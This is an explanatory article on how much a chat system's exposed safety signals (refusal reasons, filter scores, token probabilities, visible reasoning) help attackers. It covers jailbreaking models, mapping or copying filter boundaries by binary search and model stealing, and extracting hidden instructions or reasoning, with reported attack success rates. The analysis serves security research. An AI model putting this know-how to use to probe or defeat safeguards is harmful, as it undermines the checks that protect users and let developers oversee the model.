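# Whether an AI model's own safety judgements can guide attacks on that model

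## What is a safety judgement, and who can see it?

Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece (a token) at a time. Their developers forbid some uses, such as help with malware or harassment, so the systems must assess what users ask and what the model writes. A safety judgement is any assessment of whether a request or an answer is allowed. The system may state the judgement, express it as a number or only act on it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets forbidden content out of a model despite these safeguards.

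Outsiders can see part of this judging in refusals, explanations and sometimes numerical scores. Honest developers need these signals to explain refusals to their customers. But people who want to defeat the safeguards can see them too. Someone who learns which requests a system blocks, and how confidently, may be able to find harmful requests that it wrongly allows. How well this works depends on how much the system reveals and on whether its judgement of harm matches what the model will do.

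### How a guarded chat system decides

A request to a deployed system can meet three checks. A safety filter, which is a classifier separate from the chat model, may block the request. If it doesn't, the chat model may decline, because its developers trained it to refuse certain things. A second filter may then check the answer before the user sees it. According to Google's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the company's Model Armor product intercepts both prompts on their way to the model and responses on their way back. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), adds two more places for a safeguard: the standing instructions that an operator puts before the conversation, and monitoring of the model while it writes.

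All of these produce a refusal, and the user may not be able to tell which part caused it, but a developer often can. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases for the Claude models. When a filter intervenes, the response carries a "refusal" marker. When an input fails a validation check, the developer gets an error code. When the model itself declines, it does so in ordinary text.

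Most filters score content by how harmful it is, or how likely it is to be harmful, and block whatever scores above a threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the content is harmful and one for its severity, in each of four categories (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content). Google sorts both scores into four levels, from negligible to high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. The two scores can rank content differently. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to be unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe.

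These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains that other protections, against severe harms such as child exploitation, are always on. The same model can therefore have a strict filter in one application and a much looser one in another.

### Harmful, judged harmful, blocked, answered

Google's sample code includes a harmless request in which the model is told to be as mean as possible and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter is at its strictest setting. In the Python sample output, the harassment score is 0.72, which counts as medium, and the filter blocks the answer. In the Go sample output, with the same request and settings, the score is 0.0003 and the filter lets the answer through. The most likely reason is that the filter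 scores the model's answer, and a model rarely writes the same answer twice.

Four separate questions apply to this request.

- **Is the request harmful?** No. Nobody can harass the universe.
- **How harmful does the system judge it?** Fairly harmful in one run and hardly at all in the other.
- **Does the system block it?** Once, at the strictest threshold. Had the developer chosen to block only high scores, the 0.72 answer would have passed too.
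- **Does the model produce harm?** Presumably not in either run.

Conversely, a harmful request may score below the filter's threshold, but the model may then refuse it or give a useless answer. OpenAI also warns developers that its moderation model may flag even a refusal if the refusal discusses harmful content.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives these quantities separate symbols. For a request *x*, *H*(*x*) is 1 if the underlying intent is harmful and 0 if not. *S*(*x*) is the score, which is compared with a threshold to decide whether to block the request. *Y*ₘ(*x*) is 1 if the target model *m* produces a harmful answer, which is called realised success, and 0 if not. A failed jailbreak therefore has *H*(*x*) = 1 and *Y*ₘ(*x*) = 0. Harmful intent is the same whichever model receives the request, but success depends on the model, how it generates text and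 who judges the result.

### Measuring a score

Ten invented requests illustrate two measures that recur in research on safety scores. Five of the requests are harmful and five are harmless, and the filter blocks any request that scores above 0.5. The last column shows what the target model would do without the filter.

| Request | Score | Harmful? | Blocked at 0.5? | Would the model produce harm? |
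|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.85 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.75 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.40 | no | no | no |
| 7 | 0.30 | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| 9 | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0.05 | no | no | no |

The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that a test wrongly marks as positive. Here the negative cases are the five harmless requests. The filter blocks one of them, request 3, so the rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the rate to zero, but then the filter catches only two of the five harmful requests instead of four.

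AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the ranking without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Five harmful and five harmless requests make 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 21 of them. In the other four, harmless request 3 outranks harmful requests 4, 5 and 7, and harmless request 6 outranks harmful request 7. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed.

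The result depends on what counts as positive. If the aim is to predict which of the five harmful requests the model would actually give a harmful answer to, requests 4 and 7 are the positives and requests 1, 2 and 5 are the negatives, which makes six pairs. Only one pair is in the right order (request 4 scores above request 5), so the AUROC of the same scores drops to 0.17. With the threshold at 0.8, the filter would stop only requests 1 and 2, which would have failed anyway. These numbers are made up, but Luo and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind, with an AUROC of 0.220, for a score read from inside a model.

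Even a small false-positive rate can block many harmless requests. If a service receives a million requests and a thousand of them are harmful, a 5% rate means blocking about 50,000 harmless ones. This is one reason why providers do not set every threshold low, and why an attacker can usually find some harmful requests that are not blocked.

### What outsiders could see in late 2026

How much of a model's safety judgement someone can see depends on their access to the model. A person typing into an app sees only what the app shows. A developer who sends requests through a provider's programming interface (API) receives more. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, can inspect the whole model. Xu and colleagues call attackers with access only to inputs and outputs "black-box" and those with full access "white-box". The signals below are ordered roughly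 from least to most revealing.

A user who is refused learns at least that the request was blocked. OpenAI tells users "This content can't be shown" when an additional check on a cybersecurity or biology request fails. A delay can also be a signal, because OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks. This signal is noisy because, after a run of requests that look risky, OpenAI may apply the extra checks to everything an account sends for a while. A delay can therefore reflect the account's history more than the current request.

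**The wording of a refusal.** A model that declines in its own words may explain why, and filters now often return a reason too. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed five policy areas that a blocked request can fall under, including cyber harm, biological harm and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The developer usually receives the name of the area and a sentence of explanation, but no score. Google's Gemini API returns an error code that distinguishes, for example, a suspected jailbreak from a general safety block. Microsoft names the category that triggered the filter, and OpenAI uses the code "cyber_policy" when it cuts off access over suspicious security-related traffic. Anthropic also charges for some refusals in three areas where it finds few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards.

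**Category scores.** OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its outputs as an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. The outputs do not include the cut-off for a flag, and a contributor to the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* asked OpenAI to add it. Developers run the model on their own traffic, and its scores block nothing by themselves. The scores may differ from the results of the hidden checks that OpenAI runs on its chat models. Google's enterprise platform comes closer to exposing a working filter, because it can return the scores that determine what the filter blocks. Google says these scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample outputs show many more decimal places. The platform returns no scores when the filter is off, which is the default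 for recent models.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and some APIs return these probabilities. They can show how close a model came to not refusing. For example, a model that opened with "Sorry" at 51% nearly opened with something else. Xu and colleagues find that attacks using such exposed diagnostics perform well because the feedback is so informative. Access to token probabilities has become inconsistent. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, a developer switched reasoning off to obtain them, because OpenAI did not support them for reasoning output. According to a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, they worked on GPT-5.4 but not on its smaller version. OpenAI says the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reject any request to switch reasoning off. If token probabilities are still unsupported for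 reasoning output, these models don't return them.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may discuss whether the request is allowed. OpenAI does not show it to API users. Anthropic shows a summary, and one of its five refusal areas is for blocking requests for the full version. People who run an open-weight model can see its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those running the company's open-weight model can pass that reasoning on.

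**Internal activations** are the numbers a network computes as it processes a request. Only the provider can read a closed model's activations, but anyone with suitable hardware can read those of an open-weight model. Luo and colleagues obtained their scores this way from Llama, a model family from Meta. Some safety filters are also open, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, so an attacker can study them on their own hardware without sending requests to a provider.

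### What an attacker may want

The most familiar aim is to get past the filter. The attacker makes a query (one input and the response to it), looks at the result and tries again. An attack is adaptive if it chooses each query based on earlier responses. The attacker must also get the model behind the filter to produce the harmful content.

A second aim is to copy the filter. With enough queries, an attacker can use the filter's responses to train a surrogate. The attacker can then test more inputs on the surrogate in private, where the provider cannot count or block the queries. If the surrogate is a poor copy, the attacker may pursue inputs that fool it but not the original filter.

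The third aim is membership inference, which means working out from a model's responses whether a given example was in its training data. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train some filters on sensitive material, including conversations about self-harm and mental health. A successful attack can harm a former user by revealing that they once had a particular conversation. The paper assumes an attacker who sees the filter's probabilities, which Anthropic's refusals do not contain. For any of the three aims, how useful a single response is depends on how much it reduces the attacker's uncertainty, which information theory calls mutual information.

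## How much can one response tell an attacker?

Mutual information is measured in bits. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether some fact about a system is true, and thinks yes and no equally likely. That uncertainty is one bit. A response that settles the question gives the attacker one bit of information about it, a response that would look the same either way gives none, and most responses fall in between.

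*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses this measure to estimate how many queries an attack on a language model needs. According to the paper, an attacker who learns twice as much from each response needs about half as many queries. This relation holds fairly well when the attacker wants to learn one fixed fact, although the paper's formula for the minimum number of queries is wrong. The relation is much less certain when the attacker wants a jailbreak, because that requires finding an input that works.

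### Bits leaked per query

The framework has three main quantities.

- ***Z*, the signal**, is everything the attacker observes from one query. It may include the answer, the token probabilities and any visible reasoning.
- ***T*, the target property**, is what the attacker wants to know and cannot know before the response arrives. It can be a yes or no, such as whether an attack succeeds, or a whole hidden text.
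- ***I*(*Z*;*T*), the leakage**, is the mutual information between the two, in bits per query.

The definition is

*I*(*Z*;*T*) = E[ log₂ ( *p*(*Z*,*T*) / (*p*(*Z*) *p*(*T*)) ) ],

where E means the average over all cases. The fraction compares how often a signal and a property occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the leakage is zero.

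The same quantity equals the attacker's uncertainty about *T* before seeing *Z*, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Information theorists call this uncertainty entropy. For a yes/no property that is true with probability *p*, it is

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is one bit when *p* is a half and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain, so the leakage about a yes/no property can never exceed one bit.

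### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a service blocks a certain topic. Yes and no are equally likely at first, and the attacker will accept a 1% chance of being wrong. Each response gives an independent hint.

A hint that is right 90% of the time leaks 1 − *h*(0.9), or 0.53 bits, while one that is right 60% of the time leaks 0.029 bits. The weaker hint is right two-thirds as often as the stronger one but carries about one-eighteenth of the information, because a coin toss would be right half the time.

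A good way to combine such hints is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The attacker keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when it is strong enough, which in this example means when one answer leads the other by a fixed number of hints. With the 90% hint, a lead of two leaves a 1.2% chance of error, which is slightly too much, so the attacker waits for a lead of three. That takes about 4 queries on average. With the 60% hint, the attacker needs a lead of twelve, which takes about 59 queries on average.

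| | Right 60% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage per query (bits) | 0.029 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Average queries in the sequential test | 59 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum | 229 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Minimum from Fano's inequality | 32 | 1.7 | 0.92 |

### Why the published minimum is wrong

Kaneko and Baldwin's first theorem concerns any attacker who tolerates an error probability of ε. It puts the minimum number of queries at

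*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*.

(Strictly, *I* here is the leakage of the most revealing query. In the example all queries are equally revealing.)

The last column of the table is enough to refute this. If the signal equals the property, one query determines the property with no error, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries when ε is 1% and twenty when ε is one in a million. The formula also fails for the noisy hints, where the sequential test needs only about a third or a quarter of the supposed minimum.

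The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. It starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links an observer's remaining uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess. For a yes/no property, the inequality implies that *N* queries can be enough only if

*N* × *I* ≥ *H*(*T*) − *h*(ε),

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty at the start. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly observe that *h*(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε). They then conclude that *N* × *I* must be at least log₂(1/ε), which does not follow. *H*(*T*) has dropped out, and an upper limit on the amount subtracted has turned into a lower limit on the total. The final version of Kaneko and Baldwin's *Bits Leaked per Query*, which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the same proof.

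Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the form that suits this case. With two equally likely possibilities, *H*(*T*) is one bit, so

*N* ≥ (1 − *h*(ε)) / *I*.

At 1% error the numerator is 0.92, which gives the last row of the table. They also point out that the most familiar version of Fano's inequality is useless for a yes/no question, because its lower limit on the information is negative.

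This corrected minimum is valid but loose. As the tolerated error shrinks towards zero, the minimum levels off at 1/*I*, while the number of queries actually needed keeps rising. With the 60% hint, cutting the error ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only triples the sequential test's average, from 59 queries to 175. This is the slow, logarithmic growth that Kaneko and Baldwin describe. They are right about it when the signal is noisy in this way, but it doesn't follow from Fano's inequality, and it disappears when the signal is perfect.

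The paper's second theorem is that a sequential test can finish in about log₂(1/ε)/*I* queries. This is sound as an upper limit, but the proof also wrongly equates the leakage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the two directions. That divergence measures how fast evidence builds up in the test. It is at least twice the leakage, and about four times the leakage for weak signals, which is why the test in the example takes 59 queries and not 229. The formula is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of queries an efficient attacker needs than as a lower limit.

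The inverse relation between information leaked and queries needed still holds. The 60% hint leaks about one-eighteenth as much information as the 90% hint and requires about 16 times as many queries.

In the formula, the number of queries an attacker needs rises smoothly as leakage falls, and no number of queries can identify the property from a signal that carries no information. Kaneko and Baldwin instead describe a sudden change once a system leaks anything at all. They also describe the growth before that change inconsistently, calling it "quadratic" in the abstract but giving it as 1/ε in the introduction.

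They also extend the theorem to adaptive attackers. Scarlett and Cevher warn that such bounds need care, because the possibilities may no longer be equally likely when the attacker asks the next question. A query that reveals little to an undecided attacker might reveal more to one who already leans one way. A safe bound would therefore use the highest leakage across all the beliefs an attacker could hold. In the example, the bound stays the same because the hints are most informative when the attacker is undecided.

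### Extracting a hidden text

The framework is better justified when the attacker wants a long secret, such as an operator's standing instructions to a model. The attacker then has to collect roughly as many bits as the secret contains. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) states that the number of queries is at least the secret's entropy divided by the bits leaked per query.

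Kaneko and Baldwin's version for *K* equally likely secrets allows for some error:

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

A secret with 40 bits of entropy has about a trillion equally likely possibilities. At 1% error, an attacker needs at least 73 queries if each one reveals 0.53 bits, or about 1,330 if each reveals 0.029 bits. At either rate, the number of queries now depends mostly on the size of the secret, and the tolerated error hardly matters.

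This supports a simple budget recommended in *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the two researchers' university in Abu Dhabi. If a service leaks *I* bits per query and allows *N* queries an hour, an attacker gains at most *N* × *I* bits an hour. But *I* is hard to know. As *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks* notes, a model that answers a pointed question can give away the whole secret in one response. An attacker who fears detection may instead send a series of safer queries that each reveal little.

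### The experiments

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their theory on seven models: GPT-4o mini (which they label GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They studied three tasks, in which the attacker tries to extract the model's hidden instructions, jailbreak the model, or recover articles that the researchers had made it forget. They call the third task relearning.

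For each task they compared four levels of disclosure:

- the answer alone
- the answer and its logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes token probabilities
- the answer and the model's visible reasoning
- all three together.

Two of the three attacks were adaptive. PAIR has a second language model reword a request after each refusal, and GCG searches for text to add to the request. The third attack was fixed, sending paraphrases without using the responses to choose the next one. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

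Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they saw its logits, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

To test the inverse relation, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted queries against estimated leakage on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, and a slope of 0 means that leakage has no effect on it. The average slopes for the seven models ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the fixed attack.

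The researchers also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 1.0 to 0.3. The estimated leakage fell and attacks needed more queries, with the slope still near −1.

Several details weaken the seemingly impressive agreement between theory and experiment for adaptive attacks. The paper gives different sizes for the effect: a drop from a thousand queries to a few dozen, which is roughly thirtyfold; a drop of about tenfold in the results section, when the attacker sees both extra signals; and a fall "from thousands of queries to tens" in the conclusion. The experiment also capped attacks at 2,000 queries, so it cannot show how many queries the failed attacks would have needed. Kaneko and Baldwin do not state the tolerated error behind the theoretical line in their plots, so nobody can check how closely the points should match it.

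The paper reports that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but one test for DeepSeek-R1 gave a *p*-value of 0.039, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. One such result is unremarkable among so many tests, and the slopes are close to −1 in any case.

The leakage figures are estimates of mutual information, which is hard to estimate for text. For this reason, *A False Sense of Safety* (2024), an earlier study of leaks through harmless-looking questions, used a heuristic instead. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to produce three estimates, each of which tends to fall below the true value, and used the largest. Underestimating the leakage overstates the minimum number of queries an attack needs, so their method tends to understate the risk, although they call it conservative.

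### What the leakage figures measure

A deeper problem is that *T* differs between the theorem and the jailbreak experiment. In the theorem, *T* is a fixed fact that the attacker gathers evidence about over many queries, but in the experiment it is whether a particular reply succeeds, so it can change with every new prompt.

A classifier determines success or failure, *T*, from the reply, which the attacker sees at all four levels of disclosure. In principle, then, the reply alone determines *T*, and adding logits or reasoning cannot increase the information about it. If the estimates of that information rise when those signals are present, the signals may simply make *T* easier for the estimator to detect.

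Some of the inverse slope may follow from the definitions. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the uncertainty about each attempt is 0.011 bits, and no signal can leak more than that. As success becomes more common, this limit rises and the attacker needs fewer queries. Leakage could therefore rise as queries fall, even if the attacker learned nothing useful from the extra signals.

The flat slopes for the fixed attack are also less informative than they look, because that attack ignores logits and so needs the same number of queries whether or not the attacker can see them. The adaptive and fixed attacks also use different methods, so feedback alone does not explain the gap between them.

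### Finding an input that works

A jailbreaker needs to know which input to try next. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidate inputs gets past the safeguards, and the attacker can always tell from the response whether an input worked. An attacker who tries the candidates one by one still needs about 512 attempts on average, because each failure rules out only one candidate.

Now suppose that each response also gives the attacker a useful bit, one that narrows the search to half of the remaining candidates. Ten responses are then enough to identify the right one.

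Real attacks differ from this example because many inputs may work and similar inputs often behave alike. But the example suggests that logits could help an attacker by showing that one failed attempt came closer than another. Without logits, Kaneko and Baldwin's GCG attack had to estimate probabilities by sampling the model's output. Estimating a probability near 50% with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 100 samples, whereas an attacker can read the probability directly if the model exposes it. Even bare refusals may help an attacker locate a filter's boundary, and the wording of a refusal may give further hints.

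Counting leaked bits leaves out the work of searching for a prompt that succeeds. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers an attacker who knows everything about a model and about the judge that decides what counts as a breach. The paper proves that, even then, deciding whether any prompt up to a given length causes a breach is NP-complete. A successful prompt is therefore quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it gives little assurance that ordinary models are hard to attack.

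### Does feedback always help?

An adaptive attacker can do far better than one with a fixed plan. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compared two ways of choosing among known jailbreaks for a Llama model. One kept adjusting its choice as results came in and succeeded on 67.2% of requests. The other tested every jailbreak on a few early requests, then stuck with the one that had done best, and succeeded on 5.1%. The researchers chose an order of requests that would mislead the fixed plan, so the gap shows how badly such a plan can fail rather than its typical performance.

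Sometimes an attacker needs no feedback. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured an attack that sends many random variants of a request and ignores the responses. Against a Llama model without extra defences, the attack succeeded on 11.3% of requests with one attempt and on 89% within 100 attempts. With a defence called SAGE in place, it succeeded on only 3% within 100 attempts.

Attacks that see only a model's answers do not always need a thousand queries either. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested an attack that uses a judge's detailed feedback on each answer. With ten queries per request, the attack succeeded on an average of 84.4% of requests across five open models. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack, with a success rate of 14% with five queries and 31% with forty.

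Attacks also differ in how many tokens they use per query. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that PAIR, one of Kaneko and Baldwin's two adaptive attacks, succeeded often but used many more tokens per query than several competitive methods. An attack that makes fewer queries can therefore use more tokens in total.

### Do logits and visible reasoning matter as much as the figures suggest?

Attacks guided by token probabilities may weaken when an API hides those probabilities, according to the review *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025). But an attacker may be able to get a similar signal from ordinary text.

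In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks on 50 harmful requests, with at most 200 queries per request. One attack used token probabilities, and the other used only text in which the target model compared candidate inputs.

| Model | Success with probabilities | Success with text only | Average queries, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
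| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

Attacks based on text did at least as well as attacks based on probabilities wherever both were available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probability-based attack triggered GPT-4.1 mini's defences because it pushed directly for an agreeable opening to the reply, while a comparison looked more innocent.

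The query counts are low partly because both attacks began from text that earlier researchers had tailored to each model, and GPT-4 Turbo already gave harmful answers to 54% of the requests before the search began. The method also fails when a model won't make the comparison, as happened with GPT-4o mini. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacker limited to text needs about ten times as many queries as one with logits.

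A numerical rating can be less informative than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues asked an open Qwen model to rate its confidence about an image from 1 to 100, it mostly answered 0, 5 or 95, and its rating often stayed the same when the underlying probability changed. Its comparisons between two images followed the underlying probabilities much better.

The evidence on visible reasoning has a different weakness. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning by default, but Kaneko and Baldwin had to prompt GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models to think step by step. Such a prompt can change the answer as well as reveal how the model reached it. For these models, the drop to a few dozen queries may therefore reflect both the attacker seeing the reasoning and the model producing it.

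Many commercial services now hide the raw reasoning, so this signal is most relevant to open-weight models. Attackers can sometimes still recover hidden reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) describes a competition in which participants got two OpenAI reasoning models to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. *EchoCoT* (2026) shows that the number of reasoning tokens, which some APIs report, can help an attacker reconstruct the hidden text.

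### What counted as a successful jailbreak

Kaneko and Baldwin counted a jailbreak as successful when OpenAI's moderation model flagged the reply in any harmful category. Such a classifier may flag an answer that is unpleasant but useless to someone planning harm, and it may miss a harmful answer in unfamiliar wording.

The label is therefore another safety judgement, and it can be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. For jailbreaks, the figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen are the numbers of queries made before one AI system judged another's reply to be harmful. If the moderation model makes more errors on some kinds of reply than on others, adding reasoning to the output could change the number of queries without making the target model any easier to misuse.

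## Does a filter's yes or no reveal where its boundary lies?

A filter's decision boundary divides the inputs it allows from the inputs it blocks. An attacker who knows where the boundary lies can look for harmful inputs just on the allowed side. Each yes or no gives the attacker at most one bit of information, but the bits add up quickly if the attacker chooses each input based on earlier responses. Ten queries can be enough to locate the boundary when inputs vary along a single scale, though attacks on text have taken tens or hundreds of thousands of queries.

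### Halving the interval

Suppose a filter rates each input between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a hidden threshold. An attacker who can submit an input with any rating starts with one rated 0.5. If the filter allows it, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, and the attacker tries 0.75. If the filter blocks it, the attacker tries 0.25. This is binary search, and each response halves the interval that can contain the threshold. After ten queries the interval is just under 0.001 wide. Ten more narrow it to about a millionth.

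Random queries locate the boundary much more slowly than binary search. After *n* of them, the gap between the highest allowed input and the lowest blocked one averages about 2/*n*, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 queries. After the first hundred, the gap is about 0.02 wide, so 98% of further random queries fall outside it and produce a response the attacker could have predicted. Binary search always tests the middle of the gap, where yes and no are equally likely, so each answer provides one bit of information.

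The saving is a standard result in active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples to ask about. Researchers call each yes or no a label. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), if a learner needs *m* random labelled examples to find a threshold, a form of binary search achieves the same accuracy with log₂(*m*) + 1 labels.

This works because the filter's decision changes only once along the scale. Suppose instead that the filter blocks only a stretch 0.01 long, somewhere between 0 and 1. Until a query lands in that stretch, every response is "allowed" and the attacker has no interval to halve. Finding the stretch can take up to 100 evenly spaced queries, but locating its two ends to within 0.001 then takes only about eight more. For problems of this kind, *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that a source of counterexamples to the learner's current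 guess can be exponentially more powerful than a source of labels.

### From spam filters to copied models

Spam filters were an early target because a spammer can send trial messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied linear filters, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous, an attacker can recover the weights to any chosen accuracy with a manageable number of queries by using binary search on one feature at a time.

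But most features in a real spam filter record only whether a word is present, so an attacker can't search for the boundary by repeated halving. Lowd and Meek proved that, for such a filter, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case.

A spammer only needs to know how to get a message through with few changes to its wording, not every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek found a method that never uses more than twice the minimum number of changes. They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of cases, it used at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and in the worst case it used 50% more.

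The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list, and the largest number in a single run was almost 6.5 million. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack failed at the start because none of the attacker's word swaps between a spam message and a legitimate one changed the filter's decision.

Evading a filter can thus be easier than mapping it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) shows this for filters whose allowed or blocked region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The number of queries needed to map such a filter's boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but finding a nearly optimal way past it doesn't require exponentially many.

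Later research turned to copying whole models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared services that return scores with services that return only labels. A logistic regression model, which is a linear filter that outputs a probability, has one unknown number per feature plus one more. Each exact score gives the attacker one equation, so a model with 100 features would take about 101 queries to copy. In tests with labels alone, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as the attack that used scores. A less exact method, which repeatedly retrained the copy and queried the inputs on which it was least certain, needed 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

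This advantage mostly disappeared for neural networks. With the numbers of queries that Tramèr and colleagues tested, searching near the boundary was little better than random querying. Making a copy that agreed with the original 99% of the time took about 108,000 queries, or 100 per parameter. These networks therefore had only about a thousand parameters each, while some of today's safety filters have billions.

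Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used a classifier's labels to fool it without copying it. They showed that an attacker can use yes-or-no responses near a boundary to work out which direction leads across it. Their attack needed significantly fewer queries than several earlier attacks that used only labels.

### When a filter declines to decide

Some filters have a third response besides yes and no. A bank may send a payment for manual review, and a chat provider may hold an answer back for further checks. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, calls this abstaining and analyses which inputs a filter should abstain on.

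The main example is a fraud filter that rates each transaction between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the rating is below a hidden threshold *b*. The filter may abstain on 30% of ordinary traffic, but any answer it gives must be truthful. Gaikwad compares two rules.

- **Random abstention.** The filter abstains on each transaction with a probability of 30%, whatever its rating.
- **Near-boundary abstention.** The filter abstains whenever the rating is within a distance δ of *b*, with δ chosen so that 30% of ordinary traffic falls in this band. If ratings are spread evenly, δ is 0.15.

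A gaming adversary already knows *b* and wants the filter to accept a transaction very close to it. Near-boundary abstention blocks this because the filter never accepts anything within δ of the threshold. Under random abstention, each attempt has a 70% chance of success, so the adversary needs about 1.4 attempts on average. Near-boundary abstention doesn't stop all fraud, since the adversary can still get transactions accepted further from the threshold.

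A learning adversary wants to find *b*. Each near-boundary abstention reveals that *b* is within δ of the query, whereas random abstentions are unrelated to *b* and don't help. Abstaining near the boundary therefore helps the learning adversary, even though it keeps the gaming adversary out.

In one dimension this clue is worth very little, as Gaikwad acknowledges. Every accept or reject already shows which side of *b* the query fell on, so binary search works under either rule. With ratings spread evenly, the approximate average number of queries needed to narrow *b* to an interval 0.001 wide is:

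| | No abstention | Random abstention | Near-boundary abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Random queries | 2,000 | 2,900 | 1,000 |

If the filter abstains at random, the attacker loses 30% of the responses and repeats those queries. If it abstains within δ of the boundary *b*, an attacker who knows δ can search for an edge of that band and calculate *b* from it. With binary search, the choice between these rules changes the number of queries by about four, while switching from random queries to binary search reduces it by at least 99%.

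### The two query rates

For filters with more features, Gaikwad gives two rates. Under random abstention, the number of queries needed to copy the boundary grows as

*L* ~ *d* × θ × log(1/ε) / (1 − ᾱ),

and under near-boundary abstention it grows as

*L* ~ *d* × log(1/ε).

The symbols have these meanings:

- ***L*** is the number of queries.
- **ε** is the tolerated error, the share of ordinary traffic on which the copy may disagree with the filter. The attacker must get within it with a probability of at least two-thirds.
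- ***d*** is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of possible filters is. It is the largest number of inputs that filters in the family can split into allowed and blocked in every possible way. For a threshold on a scale *d* is 1, and for linear filters it is the number of features plus one.
- **ᾱ** is the share of ordinary traffic on which the filter abstains.
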